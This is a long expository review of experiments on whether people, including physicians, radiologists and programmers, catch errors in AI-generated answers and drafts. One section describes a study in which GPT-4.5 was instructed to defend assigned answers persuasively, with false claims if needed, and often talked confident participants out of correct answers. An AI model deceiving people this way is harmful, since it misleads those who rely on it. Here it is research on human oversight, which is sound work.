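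Not all of these errors were false statements. The most common kind, present in 54% of the wrong answers, was a failure to understand the question. One person asked how to use the keywords that make parts of a program public or private, and ChatGPT instead described the benefits of encapsulation, which means shielding parts of a program from one another. A reader can catch that kind of error by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing whether any sentence in the answer is true. The detection rate for false statements alone could have been higher or lower than 61%.

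### When checking is easier than answering

Answers to some kinds of question are much harder to check than others. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds: additions, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The answers came from three families of models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, and contained errors the models had made themselves.

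The researchers first surveyed people to find out which questions they consider difficult, and gave every question a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that participants would expect to get it wrong. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, while adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores 99. In a second survey, participants saw the models' answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model had not really answered), or said they were unsure. Most participants in both surveys were non-experts, recruited through Prolific.

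Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe operating region, a range of difficulty in which people rarely take a wrong answer for a correct one. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams have such a region because their answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Few people can unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", which scores 97 for difficulty, but if a model answers "acknowledgements", anyone can check by crossing off the letters. Checking an answer to which city within 27 kilometres of Toronto has the most people takes a map and population figures, which is nearly all the work of answering the question.

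The article plots these results by difficulty and gives no single detection rate. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit* reports that people typically took 10% to 40% of wrong answers to be right. This figure is second-hand and covers very mixed material, and the remaining 60% to 90% may include "unsure" and "avoidant" responses as well as detections.

Zhou and colleagues found that participants did not reject more answers as questions got harder, even though the models made more errors on harder questions and people could recognize which questions were hard. As the error rate rises and readers keep the same threshold for rejecting answers, a growing share of the answers they accept is wrong.

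The early models often failed by producing text that nobody could mistake for an answer. Later ones, which developers had trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers but also replaced many of these visible failures with plausible wrong answers. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a newer model's failures even if their own judgement stays the same. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight of these systems is a hazard. Their data support that conclusion for non-experts checking hard questions, but the anagrams are an exception. Employers could apply this by making tasks quick to check where possible, which gives reviewers a much better chance of catching errors.

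### Paying for a fact-check

In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, Buchanan and Hickman (2023) had participants read a paragraph by a person or by ChatGPT and choose to trust it, not to trust it, or to have it fact-checked. The third choice resembles a reviewer's option to look up a doubtful answer or ask a colleague before deciding. The study planned for 450 participants, 300 of whom would learn who had written the paragraph.

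Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the paragraph contained errors, as Joy Buchanan explains on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Those who chose the fact-check received a smaller but guaranteed bonus. Suppose a correct judgement pays $1 and a fact-check pays 75 cents (the amounts are invented). A participant who is 90% sure of their own judgement can expect 90 cents on average without the fact-check and should decline it, while one who is 60% sure can expect 60 cents and should take it. The choice thus shows whether a person's confidence is above or below 75%, which is better evidence of doubt than a rating on a survey scale. The measure is imperfect because people who dislike risk will take the certain 75 cents even when they are fairly confident.

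Participants who had to guess the author tended to trust a paragraph more if they believed a person had written it. Those who were told who the author was were equally sceptical of people and ChatGPT, and they chose the fact-check more often. Buchanan suggests that being told "a human wrote this" may have seemed suspicious.

Naming the author made people doubt paragraphs more, whoever the author was, which looks like a shift in response bias. Doubt is useful to a reviewer only if it falls on the paragraphs that contain errors. To show that naming the author also improved detection, we would need to compare how often people bought fact-checks for paragraphs with errors and for paragraphs without. Buchanan and Hickman's summary of their results compares authors and labels instead, so the comparison below includes no detection rate from this experiment.

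### Results from older models

Three of these experiments used GPT-3.5, and the newest models in Zhou and colleagues' study date from 2023. The error rates of these older models, such as getting half of programming answers wrong, can't be used to estimate how often the models of 2026 fail.

The detection rates may be out of date as well, though it's harder to say whether they would now be higher or lower. If developers have mostly removed the blatant errors, those that remain will resemble Nahar and colleagues' minor errors more than their major ones, and people will catch fewer of them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes users of current models as easily catching obvious errors but missing those in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. But people have also had three more years to learn what these systems get wrong, so they may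 catch more.

Friedman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 is the closest thing to an update. It found detection rates of 25% to 54%, close to the range that Nahar and colleagues found, but with different questions and readers. Zhou and colleagues have also collected dozens of mistakes by models released after their study, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples show that the models still failed on easy questions, but not how many people would have noticed.

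Better models also make it harder to trust the answer key. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) rechecked the human labels in two collections of machine-written summaries, where earlier judges had marked whether each summary agreed with its source. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, judged the same summaries and gave reasons. People then reviewed the labels alongside those reasons and found that some of the disagreements were mistakes in the human labels. Correcting them raised the models' measured accuracy by between 2% and 9%. Seeing the models' reasons may have biased the reviewers, who agreed with one another only 83% to 87% of the time. Even so, an experimenter who scores readers against a human-made key can no longer assume that every mismatch is the reader's error.

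### Comparing the rates

The table lists the published rates, with d′ calculated from them. A dash means that the article gives no single figure.

| Experiment | Readers | Model | Wrong answers shown | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, minor errors | 207 US adults | GPT-3.5 | 12 of 18, planted (6 minor) | 25% | 9% | 0.7 |
| The same, with warning | 212 US adults | GPT-3.5 | as above | 32% | 8% | 0.9 |
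| Nahar and colleagues, major errors | 207 US adults | GPT-3.5 | 12 of 18, planted (6 major) | 48% | 9% | 1.3 |
| The same, with warning | 212 US adults | GPT-3.5 | as above | 57% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Huang and Hong, no search results | 15 young adults | GPT-3.5 | 2 of 30, origin unclear | 50% | 30% | 0.5 |
| The same, with search results | the same 15 | GPT-3.5 | as above | 27% | 23% | 0.1 |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | GPT-3.5 | 5 of 8, natural | 61% | – | – |
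| Zhou and colleagues | mostly non-experts | models of 2020–2023 | natural, more on hard questions | 60–90% not accepted (press figure) | – | – |
| Friedman and colleagues | 24 professionals | GPT-5 | 7 of 15, planted | 25–54% | 19–29% | −0.1 to 1.0 |

Some of the differences disappear when unsure responses are counted the same way. Huang and Hong's 50% is twice the 25% that Nahar and colleagues found for minor errors, but Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection and Nahar and colleagues did not. If we count unsure responses as rejections, Nahar and colleagues' participants rejected 50% of the answers with minor errors and 28% of the genuine ones. Huang and Hong's figures without search results are 50% and 30%. One study had only two wrong answers, so the closeness of the match is partly luck, but the original gap clearly came from the scoring.

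Other differences come from the material or the study design. Differences between readers can't explain the gap between minor and major errors, because the same people judged both. The contrast between anagrams and questions about cities has more to do with how quickly anyone can check the answer than with who is checking. The effect of the warning label also comes from the design, since participants were randomly assigned to see it or not.

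The programmers' 61% is harder to interpret. They knew more about their material than a typical Prolific participant knows about general questions. They could also run the code, had a second answer to compare, and spent about four minutes on each question, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants spent about 43 seconds on each answer. Any of these could account for their higher rate. The table also can't show the effect of the base rate, which ranges from 7% to 67%, because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

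None of these experiments gave the same answers to different kinds of people under the same conditions, so we can't tell from them how much detection depends on the reader. The best hint comes from Huang and Hong's 15 participants, who opened an average of 20 links each, less than one per answer. Those who opened more links rejected more of the wrong answers (a correlation of 0.63). Diligent readers may catch more errors because they check more, but people who already doubted an answer may also have opened more links to confirm their doubt.

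## Acceptance of wrong answers when people use them for a task

In several experiments from 2026, participants answered questions and could consult a model, but nobody asked them to look for mistakes.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check their first thought. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a correct answer that takes some working out. In an invented puzzle of the same kind, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents. The tempting answer is 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the pair $2.40.

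In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone and gave the other 238 a GPT-4o chat window with each puzzle. These participants could ask the assistant anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the assistant's replies about the puzzle on the screen give the correct answer for about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer for the rest, each with a short justification.

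Participants consulted the assistant on 54.4% of the puzzles where it would be right and 52.8% of those where it would be wrong. After consulting it, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all the puzzles where it would be wrong, whether or not they consulted it, participants adopted its error about 42% of the time.

If we treat giving a different answer as a detection, the hit rate (H) is 20.2% and the false alarm rate (F) is 7.3%, so d′ is about 0.6 and c is about 1.1. Lay readers judging minor errors in Nahar and colleagues' study had a similar d′ of 0.7 and c of 1.0. The materials differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but both groups rejected very few answers, whether correct or incorrect.

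The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the assistant did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Participants without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so someone who accepted a wrong answer such as "20 cents" from the assistant might well have given it anyway.

Comparing accuracy between the groups gives an estimate of how often a wrong AI answer replaced a correct one. Participants with AI got 71.0% of puzzles right when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, the latter 14.3 points below the group that worked alone. If the chat window made no difference on puzzles where people didn't use it, the whole drop comes from the 52.8% where they did, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they asked for, but only about 27 of those 80 replaced an answer that would have been correct.

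A high follow rate is also weak evidence about whether AI helps on balance. This assistant was wrong half the time, yet people who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If they had behaved the same way with a more or less accurate assistant, they would still have outscored people working alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But a higher average score doesn't show that people can catch the model's errors, which is a reviewer's job.

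Participants rated their confidence in their answers once, at the end. Average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without. Both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with AI and 20 without. People who happened to get more puzzles that the assistant got wrong were not clearly less confident.

### Who resisted the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave also gave participants short questionnaires and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. People who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and followed its errors more often. People with higher fluid intelligence followed fewer of its errors. The researchers estimated that someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would follow about 93% if their trust in AI were one standard deviation higher. If their fluid intelligence were one standard deviation higher instead, they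 would follow about 48%.

These are correlations, and the one for intelligence has a simple explanation, because people who can solve the puzzle themselves know when the assistant is wrong. In a further experiment, in which some participants had a time limit, trust again predicted following the assistant, but fluid intelligence did not.

Participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, did better on the puzzles where the assistant was wrong, at least partly because they consulted it less often. When they did consult it, they followed its errors about as often as everyone else. A clearer link between need for cognition and resisting errors appeared only when the researchers pooled all three experiments, with 1,372 participants.

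In the pooled data, people who consulted an assistant that gave a wrong answer adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, gave the correct answer 19.7% of the time and gave some other wrong answer 7.1% of the time. When people overrode the assistant, they therefore replaced one wrong answer with another about a quarter of the time.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny, and they count every adopted error as an instance. But this count is based only on the answers people typed, so it also includes anyone who read the justification, tried the calculation and made the same mistake.

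### Questions chosen because the model gets them wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to a model makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer. Its five experiments had 3,132 participants in total.

Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details that online texts rarely mention, so that a model trained on such texts would have to guess. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered these questions wrongly almost every time. For instance, it said Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, when she drives a 2008 Toyota Aygo. These are natural errors, although the researchers chose the questions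 to provoke them.

In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies avoided this problem by showing one of three answers that the model had given earlier. Participants could choose whether to see the model's answer, except in Study 4, where it appeared beside every question. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

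The table gives the average share of the six questions on which participants declined to answer or answered correctly. A dash means the paper reports no accuracy figure for that study.

| Study | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
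| 2: no money at stake (812 in both rows) | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake (843 in both rows) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice unasked, no money at stake (853 in both rows) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped answering "I don't know" whenever they had access to the model. The share of correct answers also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three studies that measured it, counting only the groups with no money at stake. Advice that only filled gaps in people's knowledge would have added wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones, so, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached.

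Only Study 2 measured confidence, asking participants to rate theirs in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, since even without AI they answered "I don't know" less often than participants in the other studies.

The marking scheme may partly explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers accepted vague answers, so "a car" counted as correct for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown and blue all counted for the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. A participant without AI could therefore be marked correct for a loose guess, while one who copied the more specific "a 2007 Fiat 500" was presumably marked wrong. The marking scheme doesn't affect the "I don't know" figures, which are the study's main result.

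In Study 4, everyone in the AI groups saw the advice without asking for it. This design is the closest to office software that shows a draft or summary before anyone requests it, and it avoids the problem of people choosing whether to consult the model. With no money at stake, these participants said "I don't know" on 1% of the questions and got 7% right. Both figures are slightly lower than in Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice.

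### What paying for accuracy changed

Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often. In Study 3, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for participants with no money at stake. Among participants with access to AI, those with money at stake also gave more correct answers, by 5 to 7 points in each study. Among participants without AI, the money raised accuracy only in Study 2.

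In Study 3 by Marcoccia and colleagues, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it. They had predicted that money would increase these answers and that access to AI would weaken the effect, but the difference between the two groups was well within chance. In Study 2, money made no clear difference in either group.

Even with the incentive, people used the AI's advice and lost money. Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong, and a participant who answered "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing. In Study 3, participants with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and about 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

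The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to, since a small payment restored some of that judgement. That seems right for these experiments, but the most anyone could win or lose was 60 cents, so the results don't show how people behave when an error could lose them a client or a job.

### What the choice of questions can and cannot show

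When a model is usually right, people may follow it often out of either good judgement or blind trust. To distinguish the two, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model gets wrong. When participants adopted the model's answer, it was nearly always wrong, so the benefits of good advice could not hide the harm from bad advice.

For the same reason, the study can't show whether access to AI makes people more or less accurate overall. The 9.2% comes from six questions that the researchers chose because the model got them wrong. When they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. Participants who followed those models would have scored much higher without checking the answers any more carefully. We also can't calculate a false alarm rate, because the experiment included almost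 no correct advice.

The researchers also argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But the participants had no way of knowing that, since nobody told them which answers were right. Someone whose usual chatbot is right nine times out of ten has good reason to prefer its answer to a guess about a film they may never have seen. Accepting the advice is reasonable for that person, even if it is wrong up to six times in a row. The experiments do show that people rarely distinguished this advice from good advice, and that they felt much surer of their answers after taking it.

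Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The study had no human advisers, so his comparison relies on earlier research that used other tasks. The paper had not yet passed peer review when he gave the interview.

### Assistants that are wrong every time

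*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included human as well as AI advisers and tested whether people learn to stop following a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, by choosing between two options and rating their confidence. They got about half right, no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

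In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, with false claims if necessary. During the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

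| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Switched after four correct answers | Switched after two correct, two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | unsure | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | unsure | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | confident and correct | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | confident and correct | no | 38% | – | 48% |

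Experiment 3 gives the clearest evidence on wrong advice. Participants were initially 95% confident on average in the correct answer, and the adviser's final answer was always false. The researchers randomly assigned who received feedback. Among people whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 48% of those without feedback gave up a correct answer because of its advice, compared with 21% of those with feedback. When the adviser had always been right until then, 38% did so, but the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

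Feedback taught people to follow the adviser less, but not to stop entirely. In Experiment 1, where participants felt unsure about the fifth question, 61% switched to the adviser's answer even after seeing it fail four times. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance. The same participants rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they often took its answer despite knowing it was poor, perhaps because they had so little faith in their own.

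People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if that answer was true and 48% if it was false. This resistance to false answers did not carry over to the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, an office reviewer who corrects a mistake in one summary may trust the next one just as much.

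Much of the adviser's success came from arguing for its answer. Other participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating that answer. Without feedback, 16% of them switched after four wrong messages, compared with 48% after a conversation. An ordinary model often justifies its errors but isn't instructed to defend them no matter what, so 48% may be too high for everyday use. It may also be too low, because these participants started out confident and correct, while people tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

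### The comparison with human advisers

For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific and paired some with another participant as their adviser, while the rest talked to GPT-5. Human advisers received the same instructions as the model, and the people they advised knew them only as "an advisor". Everyone who received advice also received feedback.

Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The gap was wider for false answers. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the model persuaded people of a false answer 63% of the time and the human advisers did so 33% of the time. For true answers, the figures were 78% and 65%.

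The human advisers in this comparison were strangers who often knew no more about the question than the person they were advising. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and their messages were typically about a quarter as long as the model's. An expert colleague might persuade people at least as often as GPT-5 did. The experiment also had no adviser that was always wrong, so it can't show whether people would stop relying on a consistently wrong human sooner than on a consistently wrong model.

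In one experiment with feedback, people responded more to a model's record than to a person's. Some advisers had been wrong in half of the first four conversations. People switched to the model's final answer 90% of the time if it had been right throughout and 55% of the time if it had been right in half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

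In the first three experiments, participants who enjoy effortful thinking were again harder to persuade. Those who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly had answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade.

### From single answers to long documents

All of these experiments used short questions with a single answer to accept or reject, so participants always knew which claim to judge. Someone reading a summary of a twelve-page lease may read forty statements, one of them false, and has to work out which one to check. Errors should be easier to miss in that situation than in these experiments.

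But the person with the lease can also compare the summary with the original, whereas participants answering the film questions weren't given the film to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who rejected the advice had looked for the answer elsewhere. The puzzles have wrong answers that attract people even without AI, but people have no similar tendency to mistake a six-month notice period for three months. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their test captures only one form of reasoning. Their follow rate of about 80% is therefore good evidence that people often adopt a wrong answer to a puzzle when they ask for help, but an employer can't use it to estimate what share of the errors in a long document a reader will miss.

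## Whether domain experts detect more errors

Hospitals have physicians check a model's draft replies to patients, and law firms have lawyers check its contracts, because they expect an expert to notice what a lay reader would miss. But people use the word "expert" for someone who has any of these advantages:

- knowledge of the fact at issue, such as the notice period in one particular lease;
- professional training, such as a lawyer's knowledge of what leases usually contain;
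- experience with AI tools, including the knowledge that they sometimes invent details.

Domain expertise can help people detect errors that conflict with general knowledge of the field, but it may not help with details specific to one document. A property lawyer would reject a lease summary that said the tenant may sell the building, but could easily accept one that gave three months' notice instead of six, because both terms are plausible and legal training doesn't reveal which one this landlord chose. An assistant who typed the lease that morning might catch the error at once. Someone who has used chatbots for years might distrust every number in the summary but still not know which one is wrong.

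### Knowing the answer beforehand

An experiment by Chanda's team at the German Cancer Research Center helps to separate knowing a particular fact from having medical training. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA and could keep or change their own. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, writes an answer with a language model (here Llama 4 Scout) and cites its sources. All the physicians had medical training, but their first answers show roughly who knew the answer to each question.

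The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% when they worked alone to 82.6% with CORA. The table below gives a breakdown calculated from the published counts.

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

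When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the correct answer kept it in 31 of 48 decisions, or 65%, though with so few decisions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer did not find the correct one in any of the other 44 decisions. Overall, the physicians ended up with the correct answer in 34% of the 92 decisions. They all had the training, so the difference depended on whether they could answer the particular question by themselves. Some of the correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, which may explain part of the switching.

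By the same counts, CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had accepted all its answers. They corrected some of its errors but also rejected 61 correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes.

Physicians gave up a correct answer much more often when they thought CORA's sources supported its answer. They rated whether each citation did so, and kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one did, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers did not assign these ratings at random, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's.

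Confidence in an answer gives people similar, partial protection. Among participants in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback, the AI adviser changed people's minds 89% of the time when they began unsure and 44% when they began confident and correct. Confidence can't explain the whole gap, because the unsure group sometimes received true advice while the confident group received only false advice. People who rated their own knowledge of the subject highly had no such protection.

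*VArsity* (2025) describes a test of people with partial knowledge of a subject, in which 30 students in a power-engineering course looked for errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The problem concerned power factor correction, which reduces the current that electrical equipment draws for the same useful work. The solution contained three errors that the model had made by itself, and the students knew that their task was to find mistakes. Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, which amounts to 50 of 90 possible detections, or 56%.

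One of those students solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, but this didn't expose ChatGPT's error because the student had got the same wrong answer. The student then didn't know how to proceed.

A lack of knowledge can also lead people to doubt correct answers. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, asked trainee physics teachers to attempt a problem about the electric field of a charged rod and then to evaluate AI solutions, all of which were correct. None of the trainees accepted a solution as valid after a first reading. Those who had at least partly solved the problem could then check the physics and the mathematics. Others hesitated to accept a solution because they couldn't follow the derivation. They would presumably have hesitated over an incorrect solution for the same reason, so their caution reflects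 response bias rather than an ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), an earlier study of ChatGPT's answers, also found that students' judgments depended on what they already knew. They judged the answers adequately when they had the relevant knowledge. When they lacked it, they had trouble telling a complete answer from one that contained nothing false but missed the main point of the question.

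### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through hospital websites called patient portals, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help staff deal with the messages. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI-drafted replies. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 messages from fictitious patients, with drafted replies to review, edit and "send".

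Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a typing error in the name of a medication;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

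*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, a detection rate of about one third. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. Only five addressed the one involving ketoacidosis, and one physician caught all four.

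Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft edited the reply but left the mistake in it. A hospital that counts edits to find out whether its staff are checking the drafts would count those physicians as having checked, even though they missed the error.

After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 called them trustworthy, 15 safe to use and 14 accurate. On average, they had missed between two and three of the four planted errors. But nobody had told them this, and 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error, so their favorable ratings fairly reflected what they had noticed.

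Two of the four errors were omissions, in which the draft didn't mention a danger. The physicians missed all four errors at nearly the same rate, although omissions ought to be harder to detect than false statements. To catch an omission, a reader has to think of what a good reply would contain, not just check whether each sentence is true. With 20 participants and four errors, the experiment could have detected only a large difference between the two kinds of error.

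Published accounts of the experiment give no false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated. Physicians might have edited a correct draft because they wrongly suspected an error or because they preferred a different style. They may also read more carefully when a real child could be harmed than they did in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI drafts they were offered, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. Real users may therefore be more selective than the participants were. But these pilots counted edits, and Biro's results show that an edit is weak evidence of whether the physician found the error.

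### Experienced and inexperienced readers of the same advice

Medical training may help people detect errors even if trained readers have a detection rate of only one third, because the rate for lay readers might be lower. To measure what expertise adds, researchers have to give the same wrong answers to people with different levels of it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a rating that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

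| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, a gap of about 26 percentage points, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

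The differences in the last column exaggerate the damage, because the correct suggestions had presumably helped the radiologists reach 80%. The groups were also small, averaging nine people. The radiologists saw only a rating, with no text from a language model, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to a fluent argument for the wrong rating. It does suggest that experience protects people most when they can see the evidence. The radiologists had the mammogram and needed only the skill to read it, whereas even a skilled lawyer can't check a summary of a lease without the lease.

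*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes the same tendency elsewhere in medicine, where non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. It also reports that people defer to the AI more as its output gets harder to check.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a model's answers to questions about research in their own fields. All ten pointed out some type of incorrect answer before the researchers had suggested what to look for, and five worried that plausible but false statements would mislead non-experts. That worry is reasonable, but the study tested no non-experts, and the specialists' finding some errors doesn't show how many they missed.

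### When expert knowledge goes unused

Any primary care physician knows the names of common medicines, yet at least 13 of the 20 in Biro's experiment let a misspelled one through. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation. It helps to split the detection rate into two parts, the chance that a reviewer reads the relevant passage closely and the chance that a close reading exposes the error:

detection rate = share of errors read closely × share of those recognised

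A busy expert can catch fewer errors than a careful beginner, because detection depends on how much of the text a person reads closely as well as on how many of the errors they recognise. In an invented example, an expert who reads 40% of the passages closely and recognises 80% of the errors in them detects 32% of all errors (0.4 × 0.8). A novice who reads everything closely but recognises only 40% of the errors detects 40%. Training improves recognition, while workload and trust in the tool reduce close reading.

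Experts can do much better when finding errors is their only task. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), experts decided whether model responses to three kinds of task contained an error. They correctly judged 88% to 94% of GPT-4's responses and 97% to 100% of those by Llama 2, a weaker model. Random guessing would have scored about 53% and 69%, respectively. These figures can't be compared directly with those for patient messages because the tasks were too different, and they include judgements of correct responses as well as wrong ones. But they strongly suggest that experts can generally recognise model errors when they look for them.

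Biro and colleagues offer several explanations for the misses, most of which concern attention. The physicians may have grown less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. Physicians may also be so overworked that they welcome anything that might lighten the load. Another explanation is functional fixedness, in which a plausible diagnosis in the draft keeps the reader from thinking of others. Expertise could make this worse, since a physician who has seen hundreds of stomach bugs will find that diagnosis very natural. The experiment didn't vary the workload or the share of wrong drafts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

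*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth team improved a model's accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26% by adapting it to the way an individual physician writes. It is less clear whether this would help physicians detect more of the remaining errors. They could use the time saved to read more closely, but a draft that already sounds like their own writing gives them less reason to do so.

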